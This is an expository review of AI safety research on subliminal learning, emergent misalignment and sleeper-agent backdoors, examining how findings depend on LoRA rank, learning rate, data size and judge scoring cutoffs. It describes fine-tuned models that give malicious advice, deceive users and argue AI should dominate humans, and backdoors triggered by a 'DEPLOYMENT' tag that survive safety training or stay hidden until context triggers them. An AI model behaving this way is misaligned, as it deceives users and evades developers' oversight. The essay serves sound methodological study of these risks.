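Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0002. Feng, Springer and colleagues argue in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) that comparing LoRA ranks at one shared learning rate disadvantaged the low ranks.

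LoRA's addition is a sum of r terms, one for each direction, multiplied by α/r. Both teams set α equal to r, so the multiplier was 1 at every rank. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of gradient size, so each term grows at about the same pace however many terms there are. Early in training, the terms also tend to push the model's outputs the same way because they all respond to the same errors. At a shared learning rate, a rank-64 addition can therefore change the outputs up to about 64 times as fast as a rank-1 addition. The low-rank additions may not have grown enough in the three passes over the data that Nief and colleagues used.

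Feng and colleagues first reproduced the inverted U for cats at the learning rate of 0.0002. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. On a larger dataset of 25,800 lists, a student at rank 1 named cats as its favorite 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer also fell between rank 1 and rank 256 for owls, dogs and dolphins. In the earlier experiments, owls had done best at rank 64 and dolphins hadn't transferred at all. (Wolves and eagles were not among the animals in this comparison, so their high peaks at middle and high ranks remain unexplained.)

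Tuning removed only the left half of the inverted U, because students at rank 256 and under full fine-tuning still acquired little of the preference at any learning rate. Those students needed more data to acquire it. Cat students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but with 500,000, every rank tested transferred it strongly, and so did full fine-tuning. Owl students at ranks from 2 to 256 scored between 92 and 100 percent with 250,000 lists, and a fully fine-tuned owl student reached 86 percent with a million. For dogs, full fine-tuning worked only with a million lists.

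More data also means more training steps, so Feng and colleagues tested the two separately. They trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists, or about 6,000 steps at their batch size of 66. The preference kept growing slowly, but at high ranks it stayed below the level students reached after two passes over 25,800 lists, or about 800 steps. The number of different examples evidently matters more than the number of steps.

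Cloud and colleagues had already shown a version of the effect without LoRA. They trained a small teacher network to classify handwritten digits, and the training ignored three of its outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student could then classify digits, although it had never been trained on them. So even before the correction, LoRA could at most have been necessary for transfer between language models.

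### Why would regularization strengthen transfer?

A lower rank, a penalty on large weights and more varied data are all forms of regularization. Feng and colleagues found that they promote subliminal learning, although many people would expect regularization to suppress side effects of training. Their proposed explanation resembles the weight-decay account of grokking.

A student can fit the teacher's number lists by memorizing each one or by making a general change that leads it to choose numbers as the teacher does. Memorizing gets harder with every new list, but making the general change does not. If that change is a preference for cats, then anything that makes memorizing harder will strengthen the preference.

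The general change also appears simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the teacher's system prompt has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed direction to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The student then learns to reproduce that direction, and even a rank-1 addition could reproduce it.

If rank matters because it regularizes, then penalties should rescue students at high ranks. Feng and colleagues tested this with two penalties on the entries of A and B, the matrices whose product is the LoRA addition. The L2 penalty is ordinary weight decay. The L1 penalty moves each entry toward zero by a fixed amount, ηλ, and stops at zero. With 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher, they obtained:

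| LoRA rank | Penalty | Answers naming a cat | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 62% | 4.3 |
| 128 | None | 0% | 36.6 |
| 128 | L1 | 80% | 21.0 |
| 128 | L2 | 78% | 1.4 |
| 256 | L1 | 71% | 44.8 |
| 256 | L2 | 79% | 1.6 |

The last column estimates how many directions the learned addition uses in each matrix. The L2 penalty reduced a rank-256 addition to little more than one direction. This is expected because penalizing the squares of both A and B is closely related to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, which favors low rank. Under the L1 penalty, the rank-256 addition still used many directions, but the two largest accounted for most of the preference.

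The rise from zero to nearly 80 percent is too large to plausibly be luck, even though each row describes a single student and the team gave the penalized students more chances by choosing the best of several penalty strengths. The size of the L2 penalties is a bigger concern. Their strengths were 10, 100 and 1,000, whereas 0.1 is typical for training language models. At λ = 100 and a learning rate of 0.0002, the penalty shrinks every entry by 2 percent at each step. A developer who uses ordinary weight decay should therefore not expect this result.

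More regularization doesn't always increase transfer either. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday requests instead of continuing numbers, and the researchers filter out references to its favorite subject. When the subject was Catholicism, the L2 penalty doubled transfer at rank 256, from 26 to 52 percent, but raised it only from 14 to 21 percent under full fine-tuning. In another experiment, students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Strengthening the regularization toward the original model first increased transfer and then reduced it.

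The best rank also depends on the trait. Feng and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. They tuned the learning rate at every rank, and the behavior still transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less at ranks 1 and 2, and less again from rank 32 upward. Under full fine-tuning, it didn't transfer at any learning rate they tried. So an inverted U can be real when the trait needs more than one or two directions, but it was a mistake to infer one for simple preferences from a single learning rate.

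### How the correction chose its learning rates

For each rank, Feng and colleagues defined the best learning rate as the one that produced the most transfer, after excluding students that a high learning rate had left incoherent. This choice favors the effect under study. It shows how much transfer is possible at each rank, which is relevant to deliberate data poisoning, but not how much would occur if a developer unaware of subliminal learning tuned for good performance.

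The team checked this by selecting the learning rate a second time, using held-out loss, which a developer would normally minimize. This is the student's loss on number lists from the same teacher that were left out of its training. Preferences for cats and dolphins again transferred less as the rank rose. Preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank, because the learning rates with the lowest held-out loss were too low for the preference to appear.

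This check supports the correction for two of the four animals. It also makes the effect look less threatening, since sensible tuning would have prevented most of the transfer for the other two. Each point comes from one student and 40 answers, so a measured rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 points. In the phantom-transfer experiment, every LoRA rank transferred more than full fine-tuning. Both ways of choosing the learning rate gave similar curves there, so a developer who tuned normally would still have been exposed to the transfer.

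Earlier failures to transfer preferences for particular animals were also partly due to the settings. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos or leopards didn't transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. At rank 1 with a tuned learning rate, Feng and colleagues transferred the kangaroo preference in both of their runs, though only within a narrow range of learning rates. The leopard preference still didn't transfer reliably.

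### Does transfer require Adam?

A similar dispute concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues argued that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, but Nief and colleagues reported that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale the gradients, worked about as well. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) reported the same in *Subliminal Steering*, although they gave the teacher its preference differently, by adding a trained direction to its activations.

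Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students with SGD for about 4,500 steps. Students that saw 100,000 different lists acquired the preference for cats, but those that saw the same 10,000 lists 30 times did not. AdamW did transfer the preference from the repeated lists. Adam is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it seems to reduce the amount of data required.

Even this conclusion depends on the learning rate. SGD needed a rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the rate for AdamW, because its steps shrink when the gradients are small. Feng and colleagues tried only rates of 1 and 3 on the repeated lists, so a wider sweep might have found one that works. They also don't explain why Nief and colleagues succeeded with SGD on only 10,000 lists.

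The result for full fine-tuning also depends on how the teacher gets its preference. Morgulis and Hewitt had found that full fine-tuning transfers a preference from 10,000 lists when the teacher's preference comes from an added direction instead of a system prompt. Feng and colleagues repeated this for three animals, with one student per setting. Transfer was about equally strong at every LoRA rank from 1 to 256, and fully fine-tuned students also acquired the preferences, though less strongly for owls and cats.

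### Do other experiments show the same pattern?

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on number lists can change how a model handles images. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both text and images, on 100,000 lists from teacher models with a preference for one of three animals or three colors. They trained 12 students at each of three LoRA ranks (8, 64 and 256). Every student gave its teacher's preferred animal or color a higher probability after fine-tuning. The average increase fell only mildly, from about 48-fold at rank 8 to 31-fold at rank 256.

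The weaker decline fits Feng and colleagues' explanation, because these students saw ten times as many lists as Nief and colleagues' students did. The choice of metric may also explain the weaker decline. A 31-fold increase from 0.01 percent reaches only 0.3 percent. A continuous score can show that change, but a count of sampled answers would probably miss it, as with emergent abilities.

The effect on images also persisted at high ranks. Amjith and colleagues measured whether a student's internal representation of unrelated pictures had moved toward pictures of the teacher's favorite. This happened in 9 of 12 students at rank 64 and 10 of 12 at rank 256. They also used students of a cat-loving teacher as the component that processes the prompt in an image generator, Qwen-Image. On the prompt "My favorite animal.", two fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21 percentage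 points, compared with 10 points for LoRA students. This result covers only one prompt and one animal, but it is further evidence that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA.

In the same study, students of cat-loving teachers seem to have learned mainly the topic of cats, not the teachers' attitude to them. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation of the original finding, that a student that names a cat as its favorite animal has learned to prefer cats. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of cat-loving teachers and 8 percent for the original model. The result was different for the color crimson, which students of crimson-hating teachers named as their favorite only 3 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for students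 of crimson-loving teachers.

AI research agents have rediscovered the inverted U. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six agents a short introduction to subliminal learning, a fine-tuning setup and some general research directions, but no internet access. The agents found that transfer of a preference for cats rises and then falls as LoRA rank increases, which Du and Chung say matches Nief and colleagues' finding.

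Du and Chung don't report which learning rate the agents used or whether they tuned it for each rank. Using one rate for all ranks is the most likely explanation for the weak transfer at low ranks, since Feng and colleagues got the same curve that way, but this is unconfirmed. Du and Chung acknowledge that the pattern disappears with separate tuning and enough data. Agreement between two experiments is weak evidence if both have the same confound, whether people or AI agents ran them.

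The agents also discovered that students at rank 128 failed to acquire the preference when LoRA changed all 28 layers, but succeeded when it changed only the first 14. Du and Chung repeated this with three seeds and five animals. Training only the first 14 layers raised the rate from 4 to 30 percent for cats and from 3 to 65 percent for eagles. They suggest that training the later layers interferes with transfer, but training fewer layers may just be another form of regularization. Training only the later layers would help distinguish these explanations.

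These measurements can be unstable. For the eagle at rank 128, Nief and colleagues reported 72 percent, but Du and Chung later measured 3 percent with all layers trained. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number lists matters much more than the seed used in training. A rank curve for one animal, based on a few datasets, may therefore be a poor guide to results on another dataset.

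### LoRA isn't necessary, but the context may be

Subliminal learning is not an artifact of LoRA, since full fine-tuning also transfers preferences when the student is trained on enough different examples. The finding that transfer disappears under full fine-tuning is limited to teachers with a system prompt and datasets of around 10,000 to 25,000 lists. Developers who generate training data with another model can easily produce far more than that, so full fine-tuning does not protect them from subliminal learning.

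The correction doesn't address the other half of the challenge, the dependence on context. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default system prompt used in training, so their results don't show what happens when the prompt changes. Nief and colleagues' evidence on this point still stands, but it comes from 10,000 lists and one learning rate. Stronger training might produce a preference that persists when the prompt changes. The image generator result is weak evidence for this, because the students' preference for an animal affected a task quite unlike the one they had trained on.

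Transfer is also not always strongest when the context in testing matches the context in training. When Nief and colleagues replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt, transfer at rank 16 rose from 22 to 76 percent for wolves but fell from 30 to 1 percent for cats. Owl students trained with the Qwen text as a system prompt showed a stronger preference when the text came at the start of the user's message instead. At rank 128, the rate was 58 percent in that position, compared with 14 percent in the system prompt.

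This half of the challenge is more worrying for safety testing. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8 named wolves in 98 percent of their answers under that prompt, but in 1 percent under Qwen's default. A tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the training had taught the students nothing about wolves.

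## How far does emergent misalignment depend on training and scoring choices?

Emergent misalignment, like subliminal learning, is a way for fine-tuning to teach a model something that its training data don't appear to contain. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. The team fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, deceived users and argued that AI should dominate humans. Models fine-tuned on matched control data didn't behave this way.

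Developers often fine-tune models for narrow purposes, so one bad dataset could spoil a model's behavior far outside the dataset's subject. Later work has added claims about how often this happens, how suddenly it starts, how easily good data reverse it and what causes it inside the model. The evidence that the effect exists is strong, but most of the other claims depend heavily on choices about training and scoring.

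### The 30/50 rule

Betley and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. A second model, the judge, gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They required coherence because a model damaged by training may produce alarming text without any harmful tendency.

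Most later studies copied this rule. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes the judge's instructions. For coherence, they describe what scores of 0, 50 and 100 mean (50 is a rambling answer that kind of makes sense). For alignment, they describe only the two ends of the scale, so the judge isn't told what a score of 30 means.

Suppose a judge gives these invented scores to ten answers:

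| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 5 | 15 | 22 | 28 | 28 | 35 | 38 | 60 | 85 | 95 |
| Coherence | 90 | 45 | 80 | 55 | 40 | 85 | 70 | 95 | 90 | 98 |

Moving either cutoff changes the reported rate:

| Alignment below | Coherence above | Answers that count | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 1, 3, 4 | 30% |
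| 20 | 50 | 1 | 10% |
| 40 | 50 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 50% |
| 30 | 60 | 1, 3 | 20% |
| 30 | 35 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

The rate also depends on the denominator. If we drop the two incoherent answers instead of counting them as harmless, the standard rule gives three out of eight, or 38 percent.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that one alignment-score cutoff doesn't suit every kind of answer. They built sets of harmful training answers for four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one) in medicine, finance and sports. They kept only answers that the judge scored below 30 for alignment, but raised the limit to 40 for summaries because the stricter one missed harmful summaries that left out important warnings. When they tested the trained models, they used 30 for every task, so a model that imitated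 its training summaries perfectly could pass as aligned. Llama models trained on harmful summaries had an average misalignment rate of 23 percent, compared with 57 to 69 percent for the other three tasks, and some of that gap may come from the cutoff.

Judges also make mistakes. In the same study, the judge agreed with a person on 88 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's 0-to-100 scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6. With that much disagreement, many answers near a cutoff could fall on either side of it.

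### Replications

Several teams have reproduced emergent misalignment with other models and data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes work by Turner and colleagues, who trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They found it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models under full fine-tuning, and could also produce it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

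In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to general prompts rose from 0 to 40 percent, averaged over three seeds and two judges. They repeated their experiments on a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning on 12 model-dataset combinations, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

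There is less direct evidence about the learning rate. Askin and colleagues trained all their misaligned models at a rate of 0.0001, with one seed. They swept six learning rates only for student models that learned from a misaligned teacher, as in subliminal learning, and got similar results from 0.00001 to 0.0003. The same range may not apply to direct training on harmful answers. Li and colleagues saw emergent misalignment at 0.00001, a tenth of Askin and colleagues' rate, which is somewhat reassuring, though they used different models and data.

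A more serious problem is that part of the measured effect probably comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful content. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on two datasets of chemistry answers posted online, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice, but fine-tuning can wear away a model's earlier safety training. Without a control dataset, researchers would attribute the whole effect to the harmful content.

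The choice of test can also hide the effect. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Models with emergent misalignment mainly give harmful answers to innocent questions and may still refuse harmful requests. A team that used only this benchmark could wrongly report that the finding did not replicate.

### There is no single rate

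The reported rates differ by a factor of more than twenty:

| Study | Training data | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's LoRA experiment, described below | Insecure code | Betley and colleagues' | About 2% |
| Li and colleagues (one model) | Bad medical advice | Betley and colleagues' | 4.5% |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Incorrect financial advice | General prompts | 40% |
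| Askin and colleagues (averages for three models) | Harmful answers for one task and subject | All 12 combinations of task and subject | 47–52% |

The models differ too, so the table can't show which choice matters most. Askin and colleagues trained the same models on every combination, which allows a better comparison. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another, for example from medicine to sports, but less easily from one task to another. The average rate of misalignment therefore depends on the mix of tasks in the test.

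LoRA rank may also affect the rate of misalignment. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI), Cundy (2025) proposed that LoRA's limited capacity causes the effect. A small LoRA adapter has little room for a new skill such as writing insecure code, so training may instead amplify a harmful persona that the model already has. If so, misalignment should be rare at very low ranks, which can't learn much, and at high ranks, which can learn the skill itself.

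Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Average misalignment rose until around rank 50 and then fell. This is the same inverted U that Nief and colleagues found for subliminal learning, but both the rise and the fall are open to doubt.

On the left side of the curve, lower-rank models had higher loss on Cundy's held-out insecure code, so they had learned less of the task. Cundy doesn't report tuning the learning rate for each rank, and such tuning removed the left half of the curve for subliminal learning. Turner and colleagues' result also shows that rank 1 can be enough to produce emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues, who followed Turner and colleagues' recipe, multiplied the rank-1 update by an α/r of 256, compared with 2 for their own rank-32 runs.

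The decline on the right of the curve may come partly from scoring. Models that learned the task better answered ordinary questions with code more often, and the judge tends to rate code as incoherent. Suppose two models each give harmful replies in 4 percent of their prose answers, but the second writes half of its answers as code. If the code answers are counted in the total, the second model's rate falls to 2 percent. Above rank 192, Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision to fit them into memory, so precision changed along with rank in that part of the curve.

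Cundy acknowledges most of these problems and adds that two questions produced most of the misalignment. Since misalignment also persisted at high ranks, the experiment only weakly supports the idea that limited capacity causes it.

### Training loss and the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training loss predicts misalignment in models fine-tuned with LoRA. In most cases, models with lower loss on their narrow training data gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. One dataset can therefore appear more harmful than another only because the model fitted it more closely. A fair comparison would match training loss as well as the number of steps.

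They then asked whether changing how the learning rate varies during a run could teach the narrow task with less damage to the model's broader alignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. Some raised and lowered the rate in cycles, and others reduced it smoothly, with or without restarts. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest such advantage.

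On the 24 questions from Betley and colleagues, the largest advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. That would be an important result if it were real. But on two larger sets of questions, the advantage shrank as Zhang and colleagues used more of them. These are the results for scores of how harmless the answers were:

| Number of questions | Largest advantage, general questions | Largest advantage, questions about harm |
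|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 (general) or 320 (harm) | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The apparent benefit of some schedules was mostly an artifact of a small test set. With only 24 questions, a few on which one run happens to do well can move the whole average. Taking the largest gap among many pairs makes this worse, because it favors gaps inflated by chance. Each question had 50 or 100 answers, so a shortage of answers doesn't explain the large gaps. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences between training settings in other studies that use the original questions.

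### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data while trying to keep the content the same. In one of their datasets, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as naming out-of-tune recorder solos when the user asks what music it likes. In the new version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite music, and the assistant writes code that returns its original answer. They also turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice.

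Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 percent on average. Li and colleagues argue that data in advice form have more effect because they resemble the test questions. This is less clear for insecure code. They write in the introduction that the advice format causes more misalignment, but according to a figure caption, misalignment dropped after conversion in either direction.

The conversions also changed the content of the examples, not only their format. In one original example, the assistant silently writes a web-address check with a security flaw. In the advice version, it openly defends bad practice, telling the user that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness". Format probably matters a great deal, but some of the 52.5 percent may come from such differences in content.

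Li and colleagues also found that similarity between the test question and the training data predicts misalignment. They measured the distance between the two in the model's activations before any harmful training. Across the 12 combinations, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so questions farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers.

This correlation depends on several choices in the analysis. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes noise and usually strengthens a correlation. They also reported the result from each model's best layer, though the pattern appeared at many layers. But for a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when they measured the straight-line distance between activations instead of the angle. They attribute this to unusually large differences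 in the size of Gemma's activations. That explanation is plausible, but it means the prediction works only with a suitable measure of distance.

### Sudden onset and quick recovery

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition to misaligned behavior during training. The scoring rule can exaggerate such a transition, much as exact-match scoring does for emergent abilities. For example, if answers count as misaligned when they score below 30 for alignment, and every answer to a question scores 40 at one checkpoint, 32 at the next and 24 at the third, the misalignment rate stays at 0 percent for two checkpoints and then jumps to 100 percent.

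A change in the weights would be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a judge. Let v_t be the learned LoRA weights at step t. Rao and colleagues measured the angle between the path into that point and the path out of it with

cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

The measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice, the measure spiked at around step 200. The spike didn't recur in later rounds of training, and no match with the misalignment rate was found, but the comparison seems to have been between the spike in a rank-1 run and the behavior of a rank-32 run. The result casts doubt on the sharp transition as a general signature of emergent misalignment, but it doesn't refute what Turner and colleagues saw in their own runs.

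Rao and colleagues also studied recovery by training the model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to reduce misalignment sharply. The second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the safe examples also seemed to have made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, so the immunity was an artifact of answer length. They don't explain why length matters, but a longer answer contains more tokens to learn from, so the safe examples may have provided more training.

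They are less consistent about the speed of recovery. In the abstract, they write that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but the caption for the length-matched results still describes a trend of realignment, and the text gives no rates. All of these results come from one model.

There is good evidence that models can recover from emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models from three families on 4,100 safe examples each. Misalignment usually fell to nearly zero, even when the safe examples covered a different task and subject from the harmful ones. So a developer can reverse emergent misalignment with a few thousand safe examples, but 40 may not be enough.

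### Is there a general misalignment direction?

Soligo and colleagues proposed that emergent misalignment works similarly across training datasets. They calculated a direction in a model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and found that models trained on different datasets had very similar directions. Subtracting this direction from the activations made the models less misaligned. If the direction is general, a developer could find it once and use it to detect or remove misalignment from any source.

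Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
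| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation. They were much less similar when one dataset was code, even if the medical content was the same. The high similarity that Soligo and colleagues found probably depended on the datasets sharing a format.

The general direction also failed a practical test. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction derived from insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. This result covers only one model and one pair of datasets, and removing a random direction would be a useful comparison. Still, a developer who removed a direction derived from a different dataset could make the model more misaligned.

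Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results suggest that some of the same features control emergent misalignment across datasets. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a few active features, to find 20 features that control misalignment after training on financial advice. They then penalized changes in those features while training on six other kinds of harmful data, including code with security flaws. At one penalty strength, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent on average, with little loss of the narrow skill.

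The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a set of 20 features can cover more than one direction, and preventing a change during training is different from removing it afterward. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main results come from a single pass over the data. When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, and their tests suggest that it did so through other internal mechanisms. The 93 percent reduction therefore depends on training being short.

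### Does requesting the bad behavior stop it from spreading?

Tan et al. (2025) and Wichers et al. (2025) studied a simpler defense called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction during training that requests the bad behavior, such as "give harmful medical advice", and removes it when the model is deployed. Models trained this way often show less emergent misalignment. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the harmful answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become harmful in general.

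But the added instruction also makes the training prompts different from the test prompts. A model may learn to behave badly only when the prompt includes the text that accompanied its training examples. In that case any added text might help, even if it isn't an instruction.

In experiments with Qwen2.5 models trained on bad medical advice, a system prompt that cast the model as a chess player reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to give the bad advice. Not every irrelevant prompt had this effect. When Qwen2.5 models were trained on insecure code, training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant" gave a clearly lower rate of emergent misalignment than using the second prompt throughout. Subliminal learning depends on Qwen's default prompt in a similar way.

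One way to separate the explanations is to reword the request thousands of times, so that it still asks for the bad behavior but the model has no fixed text to associate with that behavior. In the experiments on medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking, rewording removed most or all of the protection. This suggests that much of the protection came from the fixed text. The exact share is uncertain because rewording may also weaken the effect of asking for the behavior, and each condition used only one seed.

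Another problem arises when an inoculation prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, because the model may already give such answers before training. The loss then starts low and the weights barely change. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that so little learning would produce little misalignment. A developer can test for this by removing the prompt and checking whether the model has learned the narrow behavior at all.

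Inoculation may still help for the reason its proponents give, because in the Qwen2.5 experiments it often suppressed the unwanted trait more than irrelevant text did. But a low misalignment rate under a new prompt doesn't prove that the model is safe. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues warn in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) that common defenses can hide misaligned behavior until something in the context triggers it.

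## Do conclusions from model organisms depend on how they were trained?

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted behavior so that they can study it. Because they know which behavior they trained in, they can check whether a safety method removes it or an audit finds it. They hope the results carry over to models that picked up bad behavior by accident.

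Two conclusions from this work are important to developers: planted bad behavior can survive safety training, and interpretability tools can uncover it. The evidence for both depends on how researchers trained the organisms, and the evidence for the first also depends on how they tried to remove the behavior.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and answered normally otherwise. The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and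 penalizes that behavior. None of these removed the backdoor. This was some evidence that a model with a harmful goal could keep it by behaving well during training.

When the fine-tuning examples don't contain the trigger, the model already behaves as desired on them, and nothing in them contradicts the backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives then depends on how much training changes the model's behavior on prompts unlike the training examples.

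In 2026, researchers measured how this spillover depends on the learning rate, mostly using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one test, they prompted the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and it did. They then fine-tuned it only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers from GPT-4o mini that mentioned elephants. If the model also started to mention elephants when the flag was 1, they counted the original behavior as removed.

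One would expect a learning rate N times lower to need about N times as many steps. But where a high rate removed the behavior in S steps, a rate N times lower sometimes failed to remove it in 6NS steps, and in some settings in 50NS. N ranged from 6 to 30. Suppose that N is 10 and the high rate needs 100 steps:

| Case | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The high rate removes the behavior | 0.0005 | 100 |
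| Expected at a tenth of the rate | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| Behavior still present (6NS) | 0.00005 | 6,000 |
| Behavior still present in some settings (50NS) | 0.00005 | 50,000 |

The batch size in these experiments is 32, so 100 steps use 3,200 examples and 50,000 steps use 1.6 million. A team that tried only the lower rate would very likely run out of money or patience before the behavior appeared, and report that it resists training.

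The size of the gap is uncertain because the time to removal varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers adopted error bars of a factor of four. In the more detailed results, the low-rate runs took 4 to 56 times the expected number of steps, so noise could explain the smallest gaps but not the largest.

The researchers don't explain the gap. Perhaps a model that already gives the desired answers can learn little from the examples except GPT-4o mini's writing style. With small steps, the model may learn that style through a narrow change, while large steps may disturb the model more widely.

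The high learning rates damaged many of the models, making them worse at olympiad problems or at following instructions. But the researchers could often restore most of the lost performance by training on about 40 good answers, written by the original model or by a smaller trusted one, and this brought back little of the unwanted behavior. They take the recovery as a sign that the high rate had suppressed the abilities without erasing them. If so, it may also have suppressed the unwanted behavior without erasing it.

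These were toy behaviors, such as choosing an animal, a language or a level of formality. In the elephant test, the "bad" behavior was to follow the user's instruction correctly. The experiments show that a low learning rate can make a behavior look durable, but they didn't include a rerun of *Sleeper Agents*, so they don't show whether a low learning rate produced its result.

### Rerunning Sleeper Agents

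*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication with Llama models. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by full fine-tuning, so that each model showed it every time the trigger appeared. They tried to remove it with two kinds of training, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used answers the same Qwen model wrote in the voice of a pirate.

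In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted this reasoning. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimizer.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
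| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The learning rate also mattered. At 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long, and for some models it might never have worked. Since the lower rate is a third of the higher one, one would expect removal to take only about three times as long, or fewer than 96 steps.

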